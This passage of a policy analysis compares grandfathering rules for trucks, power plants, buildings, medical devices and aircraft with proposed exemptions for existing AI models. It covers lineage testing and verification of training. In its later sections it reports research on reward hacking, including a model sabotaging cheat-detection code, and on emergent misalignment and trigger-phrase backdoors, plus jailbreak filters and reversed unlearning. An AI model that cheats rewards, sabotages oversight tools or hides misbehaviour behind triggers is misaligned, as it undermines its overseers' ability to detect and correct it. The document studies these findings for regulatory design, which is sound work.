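The EPA restricted gliders in its 2016 greenhouse gas rules for heavy vehicles, but allowed small manufacturers to build up to 300 non-compliant ones a year. The next year it proposed to lift the restrictions, arguing that a glider was not a "new motor vehicle" under the Clean Air Act. On 6 July 2018 the EPA said it would not enforce the 300-unit cap, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *GHG Phase 2 Glider Kit Restrictions to be Enforced After All*. A federal court suspended that decision within two weeks, and the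 agency withdrew it.

The current status of the glider restrictions is less clear. In February 2026, the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all the agency's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026), the repeal took effect on 20 April and removed the greenhouse gas regulations from the part of the federal code that covers heavy vehicles. The glider restrictions were in that part, but they also concerned soot and nitrogen oxides from old engines, so the repeal does not by itself settle whether they still apply.

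A glider truck has an old engine in a new body, so dating the truck by its engine exempts the part that causes the pollution. Dating an AI model by its base weights would similarly exempt the part that holds much of what the model can do. But further training can make old weights much more dangerous, whereas putting an old engine in a new truck does not make the engine dirtier. Developers can also build any number of products on copies of one base model, while an engine fits only one truck at a time. A licensing law could avoid the glider problem by dating each model from its latest substantial training run.

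### Comparing weights to find a common ancestor

A law that uses descent as a criterion needs evidence of which model came from which, but developers often don't provide it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research finding that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, have no documented parent.

Lineage disputes can be hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models had a correlation of 0.927 on one measure of how weights vary between layers, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet before any neutral party could rerun it.

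Zhu and colleagues' test relies on the random weights that pre-training starts with. Each layer contains thousands of calculating units, and their order is arbitrary. The test finds the closest match in one model for each unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit usually matches the one in the same position. If developers trained the two models independently, the matches fall in random order. The result is a p-value, the probability that independent models would line up at least this well.

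A lineage test can show where a model came from without showing that it is still much the same. One such test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 Llama-type models. One of these models, Llemma, had received 750 billion more tokens of training than Llama 2, equal to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training. If one outside company had done all this extra training, it would have exceeded the European one-third criterion, yet Llemma's descent from Llama 2 would still have been obvious.

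This test only works on two models with the same architecture, and a developer can defeat it by reordering a model's units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that compares how units respond to the same inputs. It works across different architectures and can trace individual layers. For example, it identified which layers Meta had taken from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to make a smaller model. The test still worked after the researchers retrained any single layer block from scratch. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for unrelated pairs of models looked much like true p-values.

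Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. The developers tested the tool on Monarch-7B, whose creator had published the merge recipe.

| Parent | Published share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 37.1% |
| Second | 34% | 34.7% |
| Third | 30% | 29.1% |

The tool got close to the recipe, but it needed a list of possible parents and labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. In a separate ancestry test, it identified the right parent for all 13 models and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small enough that the true false-match rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, even if the 107 comparisons were independent. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded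 an older model from 32 layers to 48.

No comparison of weights can identify a student's teacher, because a student that starts from random weights inherits none of the teacher's.

### Tracing a model through its answers

Regulators may not have the weights of a model that customers can use only through a website. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a black-box test, meaning one that uses only a model's answers. The tester gives a suspected parent and child the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token:

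agreement = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

The tester also measures the child's agreement with unrelated control models. If the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more than with any control, the tester treats the two as related.

In an evaluation on more than 600 models with 3,000 prompts each, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were correct. With more prompts, it found more real relationships but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities between models with no common ancestor. When the testers named one suspected parent in advance, nearly all the reported relationships were correct. That setup is probably closer to a licensing case, where a developer would claim that its model descends from a particular exempt model.

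The study used models with no more than 4 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have, and did not test developers deliberately trying to evade detection. Nikolić and colleagues also acknowledge that heavy retraining or architectural change can erase the similarities their test relies on. Badly chosen controls can also cause errors. Two medical models might agree because both learned the same medical facts, so a tester needs other medical models for comparison.

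*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids controls by using the order of the training data. Models predict recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If a developer shuffled its data at random, a model descended from the developer's predicts the later examples better, even when the effect on any single example is tiny, but there is no reason for an unrelated model to do so.

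Kuditipudi and colleagues tested their method on more than 40 models derived from the Pythia and OLMo families. For all but six, the probability of such a strong result by chance was about one in 100 million or less. The method could still detect the data order from one OLMo model's first pass through its data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, with a p-value below 0.0001. But that test required 256 million tokens of queries, and the tester needs at least part of the original data order, which few commercial developers publish.

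Researchers mostly designed these tests to catch people who hide a model's origin. A developer seeking an exemption would instead want to prove that its model descends from an old one. It could do this without deception by starting from exempt weights and training them with several times their original compute. A lineage test might correctly confirm the descent, and the developer could then claim the old exemption for a largely new model, much as sellers of glider trucks did by putting old engines in new bodies.

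### The European rule as a test of identity

Orrick reads the European life-cycle rule to mean that later training by a model's original maker never creates a new model. On this reading, the rule considers both which model the new version came from and who trained it. The maker could presumably convert its model to a mixture of experts or add image input, and it would still count as the same model.

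This makes sense for documentation, because the maker can keep one continuous record instead of starting again after every update. Starting again would mean a lot of paperwork for a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does.

The life-cycle rule is much less suitable for deciding how long an exemption lasts, since it puts no limit on the maker's retraining. Mergers also cause a problem because they join two life cycles. Suppose a maker merges a model it put on the European market before August 2025 with one it released later. The older model has until August 2027 to comply, while the newer one had to comply on release, and the life-cycle rule alone doesn't determine which date applies to the merged model.

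A licensing law could keep the life-cycle rule for documentation but tie the exemption to the exact weights that existed on the cut-off date. Any model trained or merged from those weights, whoever made it, would count as a modified version and would stay exempt only while it remained below the law's triggers. The law could also apply those triggers to new harnesses and input types, even when the weights stay the same.

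## Exceptions for changes that improve safety

The triggers that end an exemption can also discourage repairs. Suppose the developer of an exempt AI model discovers that the model sometimes gives useful answers to questions about growing a dangerous virus. Further training could teach it to refuse. But if any further training ended the exemption, the repair would cost far more than the training itself, and the developer might leave the fault alone.

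A safety exception removes that problem but can create a loophole. Most upgrades improve safety in some respect, so if the owner's stated purpose is enough to qualify, an ordinary upgrade can pass as a safety measure. Legislators can guard against this by making the exception also depend on what the change does, or by excusing only the minimum work needed for safety.

### Controls that add a second pollutant

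In 2002 the EPA excluded pollution control projects from New Source Review, extending an exclusion it had given power stations in 1992. It did not want the permit programme to discourage owners from installing pollution controls. Some controls reduce one pollutant but add another. A thermal oxidiser, for example, burns off the organic vapours from a paint shop, but its flame produces nitrogen oxides. Under the exclusion, the shop's owner could install an oxidiser without a New Source Review permit if the net effect was "environmentally beneficial", even if nitrogen oxides rose by more than the threshold that usually triggered review.

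The D.C. Circuit struck down the exclusion in *New York v. EPA* (2005), a different case from the 2006 decision of the same name. The EPA conceded that installing a control device was literally a change, but argued that Congress could not have meant to discourage such projects. The court found no evidence of that intent. Congress had written some narrower exceptions itself, including one for clean coal technology, and in 1970 it had rejected a definition of modification that left out "pollution abatement facilities". The court also found that the literal reading was not absurd, since Congress could reasonably have thought that trade-offs between pollutants were too difficult to measure.

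Suppose an oxidiser removes 300 tons of vapours a year and adds 50 tons of nitrogen oxides. After the ruling, the owner of a large plant needs a permit, because 50 tons exceeds the 40-ton threshold and a cut in one pollutant can't cancel an increase in another. A design that added only 30 tons would need no permit under the main programme.

The court based its ruling on the wording of the statute, so the ruling doesn't show that such an exception is bad policy. The court acknowledged that a broader permit requirement might lead firms to keep older, dirtier equipment. It also upheld another part of the 2002 rule that gives owners some of the same freedom. An owner can accept a ten-year cap on the whole plant's emissions of a pollutant, set at the baseline plus a margin, and then change equipment freely as long as the total stays below the cap. Nobody then has to decide whether a project is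 really meant to control pollution. In six EPA pilot projects with similar permits, participants cut their emissions to between 27 and 83 percent below their caps, partly to leave room for later expansion. However, there were only six pilots, and they used shorter baseline periods than the final rule.

### Dangerous wiring and historic houses

The flood rule excludes some safety work from the fifty-percent calculation. To be excluded under FEMA's *Substantially Improved Building*, the work must correct an existing health, sanitary or safety code violation that a local official has identified, and it must be the minimum necessary to assure safe living conditions.

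The owner of the $200,000 house in the earlier example plans $105,000 of work, including $20,000 of rewiring. An official has cited the kitchen wiring as dangerous, and the minimum repair would cost $12,000. Excluding that amount leaves $93,000, or 46.5 percent of the house's value, so the exemption survives. If the minimum repair cost only $4,000, the ratio would be 50.5 percent and the exemption would end. Without a citation, the owner could exclude nothing, even if the wiring were just as dangerous.

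This exception is hard to abuse because the owner cannot invent the hazard or add improvements to the repair. It also covers very little, so an owner who wants to make the house safer than the minimum gets no help with the extra cost.

The exclusion for historic buildings protects heritage rather than occupants. It covers any alteration that lets the building keep its historic designation, so an owner could spend more than a house is worth on restoring it and still leave the floor below the flood height.

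### Repairs to medical devices

The FDA has no general exception for safety improvements, and a change meant to make a device significantly safer usually needs a new 510(k). This requirement can delay a useful repair, but a badly designed repair could harm patients whom the old device would not have.

Whether a safety fix needs review depends partly on the severity of the hazard. In one example in the software guidance, a motor in a laboratory machine can overheat during maintenance and cause a minor burn, so the maker adds a ten-minute time limit. The FDA's question about new risks does not trigger a review of this change because the burn would not be serious. If a new safeguard is necessary to prevent serious harm, however, the maker probably has to submit it for review, so the most important repairs may take longest to reach patients.

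Changes made solely for cybersecurity usually don't need FDA review, but the maker must first analyze the change and find that it has no other impact on the device. In one FDA example, a maker can encrypt a device's configuration file, require passcodes from remote users and log them out after a set time, all without review. A passcode that could lock a doctor out in an emergency would presumably not qualify. The maker can also release a change that needs no review while another is waiting for clearance, if the first doesn't depend on the second.

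Security changes can still create security problems. In later guidance on connected devices, the FDA lists changes to encryption algorithms among those that may affect cybersecurity, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance*. That guidance applies to changes that already need a submission.

### Aircraft equipment that might fail

Pilots of small aircraft can benefit from equipment that no regulation requires, such as terrain warnings and smoke detectors. But FAA's *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction* (2022) acknowledges that the high cost of certification has long been a barrier in aviation. FAA's policy *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) created a simpler approval for such equipment in small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not in airliners.

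The applicant must assume that the equipment will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would have at most a minor effect. Equipment whose failure could do more harm needs a fuller safety analysis. The equipment must also supplement the aircraft's required instruments without replacing them, and the owner may take no "operational credit" for it, so a pilot could not, for instance, use a new display to justify a flight that the rules would not allow with the required instruments alone.

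The simpler approval covers the equipment but not its installation. If installing it means a major change to the aircraft's design, the applicant still needs a supplemental type certificate or a similar approval. For this reason, some autopilots that move the main flight controls did not qualify for the simpler approval.

### Security updates in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Most of the requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A substantially modified product counts as new. The European Commission published draft guidance on the Act in March 2026 and adopted it on 27 July, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding.

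A software update is usually not a substantial modification if it doesn't change the product's purpose or introduce new security risks. The Commission amended the final text to make clear that a security update can still be one. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of an update that adds an interface that outsiders can reach and that the original risk assessment did not foresee. The European Union (2024) states in the Act's preamble that packaging a new feature with a security patch does not affect whether the feature is a substantial modification.

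The consequence of a substantial modification is also mild. Makers need not repeat tests for aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, and Orrick notes that substantially modifying a pre-2027 product does not require bringing the entire product into compliance. An owner who risks losing only part of an exemption has less reason to avoid a repair, so a narrower safety exception can be enough.

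| Exception | Required purpose | Required effect | Limited to the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution control projects, until 2005 | Pollution control | Net environmental benefit | No |
| Cited code violations | Correcting the violation | None | Yes |
| Historic buildings | None | Building keeps its designation | No |
| Device cybersecurity | Cybersecurity only | No other impact | No, but nothing else may be included |
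| Optional aircraft equipment | Safety | Failure has only a minor effect | No, but it may only supplement |
| European security updates | Not decisive | No new purpose or unforeseen risk | No |

None of these rules excuses a change on its stated purpose alone.

### Filters, refusals and corrected rewards

Some safety changes to an AI model leave its weights unchanged. One is adding a filter, a separate program that checks users' requests and the model's replies and blocks dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of filters on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 10,000 prompts written to get around its safeguards. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent.

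The FAA's assumption of failure works well for filters. If a new filter stops working, users have access to the same model as before, so the filter has added little risk. A ban on operational credit would also be useful, because a developer might otherwise add a filter and then relax the model's other safeguards. Better security on the servers that store the weights is also easy to exempt, since it doesn't change what the model can do.

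Safety improvements are harder to separate from other improvements when they come from training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on people's example answers and rankings, partly to make it more truthful and less toxic. The training also made the model much more useful. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest version this way took about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2 percent of GPT-3's original compute. A developer could truthfully call this training a safety measure, and a competitor would be equally justified in calling it a major upgrade.

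Safety tests don't always separate safety gains from capability gains either. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models and found that scores on several safety tests, including one for truthfulness, closely tracked general ability. A developer could therefore cite a better safety score when it had mostly made the model more capable.

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied it to a model with 7 billion weights. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant biology fell from 64 to 31 percent, where guessing would score about 25 percent. Its general knowledge score fell by only one point. But in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the lost ability, which suggests that the method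 had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. This is another reason not to allow netting between test scores.

A developer may also need to correct a reward function, the rule that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. If a faulty rule gives full marks to a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, the model learns to cheat. Repeating the training with a corrected rule should make the model more honest. The model should also become a better programmer, because it now has to solve the problems.

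### Small training runs with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

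Two comparison models, neither of which became broadly hostile, help explain the cause. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the requests explained that the code was for a security class. A regulator who looked only at the assistant's answers could not have told this second dataset from the harmful one.

A follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. The effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and it also appeared, though less strongly, in an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights. If the examples averaged 500 tokens each, fine-tuning the Qwen model took about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1/17,000 of a 10²² FLOP limit.

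A faulty reward function can have similar results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

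In these experiments, researchers trained models on flawed examples or rewarded them for cheating, so the results don't show that careful refusal training does similar damage. Small repairs can also have broad benefits. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour in a model that narrow training had damaged. Still, a developer can't assume that a change made for one narrow purpose will leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged.

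### Conditions for an AI exception

The importance of a safety exception depends on the trigger. If compute alone ends the exemption, a developer that makes a large repair loses the exemption unless a safety exception applies. Under the hybrid rule described earlier, the exemption ends only if test scores rise enough, so the main problem is that testing delays the repair. Suppose a developer has added 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in ordinary updates since its last test when it discovers a serious fault. Refusal training to correct the fault takes another 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which brings the total above the 10²² threshold for a test before release. A safety exception could let the developer release the repair immediately and test it within 30 days.

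The law would then have to prevent developers from using this route for upgrades. It could require that a repair not increase dangerous capabilities, but it would need to allow for chance variation in test scores. If any increase in the score counted, about half of all harmless repairs would be rejected, because chance alone puts the new score above the old one about half the time. On a 2,000-question test, an allowance of about 3 points above the score of the version at the cut-off date would avoid most of these errors.

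A test of capabilities alone would still reject some good repairs, such as a corrected reward function that also improves the model's programming, and it would allow some harmful changes. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o more hostile but not obviously more capable, so such a test might have missed the damage. The developer should also have to show that the model's behaviour has not become worse on a broad set of subjects.

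A compute cap would limit how much a developer could upgrade a model while calling the change a repair. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP over any six months would let a developer train a model with 100 billion weights on about 1.7 billion tokens, which is probably ample for most refusal training. It would not cover repeating a reinforcement learning run of 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP with a corrected reward, so the developer might keep a model that cheats. The law could allow such a run separately if the developer started from the weights saved before the faulty run and used no more compute than that run did. Better training tasks could still produce a more capable model with the same compute, so it would be sensible to test the model before release.

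The developer should also have to notify the regulator of the fault, the change and the expected effect before releasing the repair. This would stop the developer from relabelling an upgrade as a repair after a bad test result. Publishing the notice could alert attackers to a weakness that still affects some users, so the details should stay confidential at first. Notices could become routine paperwork if a company updates its model several times a day, as Cursor does. A single notice could cover a series of similar repairs, as long as their compute was added together.

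Testing after release is the riskiest condition, because people use the repaired model before anyone knows whether the repair worked. A later test can also miss problems. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase, and the model gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present. A regulator that tested MacDiarmid and colleagues' model only in conversation would have thought it was safe.

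If a repair fails its test, the developer can withdraw it, but that brings back the original fault. The developer should therefore be able to try a narrower repair, or add a filter in the meantime, without losing the exemption because of an honest mistake. A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights are public, so it has to test the repair before releasing it.

The European rule on bundled features suggests one more condition, that the developer must release the repair by itself. This may require an extra training run when the developer would rather include the repair in its next update, but if the changes were combined, the regulator could not tell which one had raised a score. The table applies these conditions to five changes.

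| Change to an exempt model | May the developer release it before testing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New filter, with other safeguards unchanged | Yes | The weights are the same |
| Refusal training (5 × 10²⁰ FLOP) | Yes | Below the cap |
| The same training, combined with new programming data | No | Includes an upgrade |
| Reinforcement learning repeated with a corrected reward (1.5 × 10²³ FLOP) | No | Far above the cap |
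| Refusal training for a new version with public weights | No | The developer could not withdraw it |

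## Who decides, what is recorded and how a change is detected

Someone has to decide whether each change meets the trigger, and the owner usually knows far more about the change than the regulator does. A legislature can let the owner decide alone and record the reasons, require the owner to notify an authority, or make the owner wait for approval.

Makers of medical devices often decide for themselves whether a change needs new FDA review. They record the decision in their own files, which the FDA may not see unless it inspects the company or the device injures someone. The maker doesn't have to wait for the FDA before making the change, but a mistaken decision can stay hidden for years.

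Aircraft manufacturers have to wait for the FAA's approval. This makes a new model hard to hide, but approval can take years, as it did for the 737 MAX 7. Regulators can also approve something they don't fully understand, as the FAA did with MCAS.

New Source Review falls between the two. The owner of an exempt plant forecasts its own emissions, and the size of the forecast increase determines whether the owner must get a permit, monitor the plant, keep a file or do nothing.

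### The "reasonable possibility" rule

In 2002 the EPA decided that owners who forecast no significant emissions increase would have to keep records only if there was a "reasonable possibility" of one, a phrase it didn't define. The D.C. Circuit objected in 2005 that an owner could decide there was no such possibility, keep no records, and leave the EPA with nothing to check. The EPA argued that it could always inspect plants and demand information, but the court answered that "even inherent authority depends on evidence".

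The EPA then set the line at half the significance threshold, or 20 tons a year for sulfur dioxide. The Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy* (2013) explains the steps. The owner first leaves out any part of the projected emissions increase that it may attribute to rising demand. If the rest is at least half the threshold, the owner must monitor emissions for five or ten years. If it is less than half, the owner adds the excluded emissions back in. If the total reaches half the threshold, the owner must keep its calculations but doesn't have to monitor emissions.

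| Forecast increase | Share the owner attributes to demand | Remainder | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tons | 10 tons | 50 tons | Get a permit |
| 60 tons | 30 tons | 30 tons | Monitor emissions |
| 60 tons | 50 tons | 10 tons | Keep the calculations |
| 15 tons | 5 tons | 10 tons | None |

The first three owners expect the same increase. Their duties differ only because they attribute different amounts of it to demand, and they make that estimate themselves.

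### The overhaul at Monroe

In March 2010 DTE Energy began a $65 million overhaul of a coal unit at Monroe, Michigan. It forecast that annual emissions would rise by 3,701 tons of sulfur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides, each more than 90 times the threshold. DTE attributed the whole rise to demand, which reduced the increase that counted against the threshold to zero. It sent these figures to the state environmental agency the day before work started, and the agency did nothing. The EPA learned of the project in May and issued a notice of violation on 4 June. DTE finished the work on 20 June.

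The government sued that August. The trial court held that the suit came too early, because nobody yet had the data to show whether emissions would rise. In 2013 the Sixth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. The majority held that the EPA could act before emissions rose if an owner made no forecast or broke the rules for making one, for example by using a threshold of 400 tons instead of 40. But the EPA could not "second-guess" forecasts so freely that owners would in effect need its approval.

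Judge Alice Batchelder dissented, arguing that if the EPA could ask a court to stop a project because it disagreed with the forecast, owners already needed approval, and the only difference was which side had to sue. That difference matters more than she allowed, because a project that needs approval waits until the authority acts. DTE's project went ahead while the EPA was still finding out about it.

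The trial court ruled for DTE again, partly because the unit's emissions had not risen. The Sixth Circuit reversed again in *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), but each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Judge Martha Daughtrey found that DTE had given no evidence for its claim about demand. Breakdowns had kept the unit out of service almost 20 percent of the time, and the overhaul would let it run at least 12 more days a year, so DTE could not show that the projected increase was unrelated to the work. Judge Batchelder voted with her only because the 2013 decision was binding. Judge Rogers, who had written that decision, dissented because he thought DTE had met the basic requirements. In *The NSR Regulations Still Make No Sense*, the environmental lawyer Jaffe (2017) complained that the EPA had won on the opinion of a single judge.

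DTE could fairly say that people near the plant had suffered no increase in emissions. But the lower emissions are weak evidence that the forecast was sound when DTE made it, because demand for its electricity had fallen. All three judges accepted that, under the 2013 ruling, later emissions could not settle whether DTE had followed the forecasting rules.

The EPA has since changed its policy on using this power repeatedly. Pruitt (2017), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, told regional offices not to second-guess a forecast that followed the correct procedure, unless it contained a clear error. The EPA would not normally sue until actual emissions had risen significantly. Owners could also base a forecast on their own intention to hold emissions down. Regan (2022), in a memorandum also titled *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, withdrew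 the policy. Zeldin (2025), in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, restored it, arguing that Regan had given no reasons for withdrawing it and had not replaced it. Zeldin announced the decision at a White House meeting on AI, as part of an effort to get data centres built, according to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Plans to Restore Policy Preventing ‘Second Guessing’ of Emissions Estimates* (2025).

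The policy removes most of the risk that the federal government will sue before emissions rise, but it is not binding law. It doesn't overrule the Sixth Circuit, and environmental groups can still sue owners. Owners avoid delay, but the EPA may discover a bad forecast only after years of extra pollution.

### Records for an AI model

Requiring approval for every change would not suit AI developers. If approval took 30 days and a developer updated its model weekly, four or five updates would be waiting at any time, each built on one that the regulator had not yet approved.

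Tiered requirements like the EPA's would work better. Under the hybrid rule described earlier, a developer must test a model before release once it has added more than 10²² FLOP since the last test. The law could also require the developer to notify the regulator at half that amount, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The distilled model that escaped testing for up to six months had used exactly that much, so the regulator would have known about it and could have demanded an early test. But the lowest tier should be stricter than the EPA's, which lets some owners keep no records, because training logs cost little to store and small runs can add up to the testing threshold.

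Regulators also need a record of each exempt model as it was on the cut-off date. The developer could register the training compute, the results of capability tests with the settings used, and a cryptographic hash of the weights. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code even if the file holds a trillion weights. Changing one weight produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code or to recover the weights from it. A developer can therefore give the hash to a foreign government without revealing the model.

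| Later check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same hash | The file is the one the developer registered | Whether customers are using that file, whether modified copies exist, and whether the safeguards or tools have changed |
| Different hash | The file has changed | Whether anyone has trained the model further or made it more capable |

Saving the weights in another format or at lower precision changes their hash, even without any training. Hashing each layer separately would at least show which layers differ. To assess the change, inspectors would also need training logs, capability tests and perhaps a test of whether one model was derived from the other.

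A hash of the compute records has a similar limit. It shows that nobody has edited the records since the developer registered them, but the developer could have registered false ones. A developer might also register hundreds of half-trained models in case one proves useful later, so the law should limit registration to models already in use on the cut-off date.

### Telling running from training

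If companies in the United States and China both hold exempt models, and each government suspects the other of helping its own companies cheat, neither has much reason to trust a note in the files of the other country's companies, or approval by a regulator there that might ignore violations. The EPA's policy changes show how much enforcement can vary even within one country while the law stays the same.

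Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips.

Numerical precision is a poor clue to whether chips are training a model or only running one, because training does not always need more precise numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. The weights in the chips' memory are a better clue, because they change constantly during training and stay fixed when a model is only running. The paper rates monitoring the weights as moderately feasible and estimates that the work needed would take less than three years.

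Inspectors could also check the model's replies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world and records a hash of everything that passes. The company keeps the full requests and replies. Inspectors could later choose some replies at random and have the company generate them again with the registered weights, under supervision. If one reply in a hundred came from a modified model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

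Re-running is the harder part, and the paper leaves it to other work. A modified model may give the same answer as the original to an easy question, and rounding differences between chips can change a reply even when the weights are the same. A device at the edge of the data centre can't observe training that stays inside. The paper suggests adding devices to the internal network, where they could capture the numbers the chips exchange as they compute.

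Inspectors could recompute small samples of a declared training run to confirm that it did what the developer reported. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model they cannot inspect. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks, records the values passing between blocks at each step and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer picks a block and some steps, and secure hardware recomputes only those. A regulator could use a similar method, but rival governments would both have to trust the maker of the secure hardware, and checking one declared run doesn't rule out a secret one.

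A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without trusted hardware and without revealing the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which proving a single inference by a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds. The paper itself roughly estimates that such proofs multiply the computing needed by 500,000, so one second of work would take nearly six days. Existing versions also reveal the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret.

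| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Comparing hashes of weight files | In everyday use for files of all kinds |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one inference | Demonstrated, but far too slow for routine use |
| Recomputing samples of a declared run | Designed for companies and their customers, not for rival states |
| Recording hashes of a data centre's traffic | Proposed, with the re-running of replies left to other work |
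| Watching for weight changes in memory | Proposed |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring inside chips | Proposed |

Reinforcement learning makes all this harder, because much of the work is running the model to generate attempts. A developer could do that openly in a monitored data centre, then adjust the weights elsewhere. In the earlier example, where the developer trains on only the best quarter of its attempts, adjusting the weights takes 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could complete that step in two weeks if the model fitted in their memory. Inspectors would therefore have to watch for large sets of scored attempts leaving the data centre, as well as for training inside it.

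### When the exemption turns out to have ended

Daughtrey required DTE to support its claim about demand because the EPA could not evaluate the claim without DTE's facts. The information gap between an AI developer and its regulator is even wider, so the developer should have to prove that its model is still exempt. If the model's hash changes, the regulator could presume that the exemption has ended unless the developer shows otherwise with training logs and test results. If the developer has honestly lost some logs, the regulator should test the model before treating the exemption as over.

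Penalties have to make up for the violations that nobody finds. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

fine > gain from the violation ÷ chance of detection

If a developer saves $40 million by avoiding full regulation and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter it. When the EPA defended its accounting rule in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, it relied on civil and criminal penalties to deter owners from manipulating their figures. These penalties work only if the EPA detects enough violations. Fines are less effective between countries, since a government may decline to collect them from its own companies. Other countries would then have to rely on measures such as sanctions or closing their markets.

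The regulator also has to decide what happens to a model that people are already using. While the Monroe case was pending, the trial court ordered DTE not to run the unit more than it had before the overhaul. A court could order an AI developer to restore the registered version during a dispute, if the developer had kept the old weights. If the changed model posed little immediate danger, the regulator could give customers a few weeks to adapt their products.

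If the developer loses, it should have to bring the changed model under full regulation or withdraw it. It could keep the exemption for the original weights, which are no more dangerous than they were on the cut-off date, but it should still pay the fine. Without a fine, it could try unlawful upgrades at no risk and return to the original weights whenever somebody noticed. The regulator should also check any other models the developer has merged with the changed version or trained on its answers.

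None of this works well once the modified weights are public, even if the regulator fines the developer and orders websites to stop distributing the file. A developer should therefore need approval before publishing a modified version of an exempt model, even for a change so small that the developer would otherwise only have to record it in its own files.
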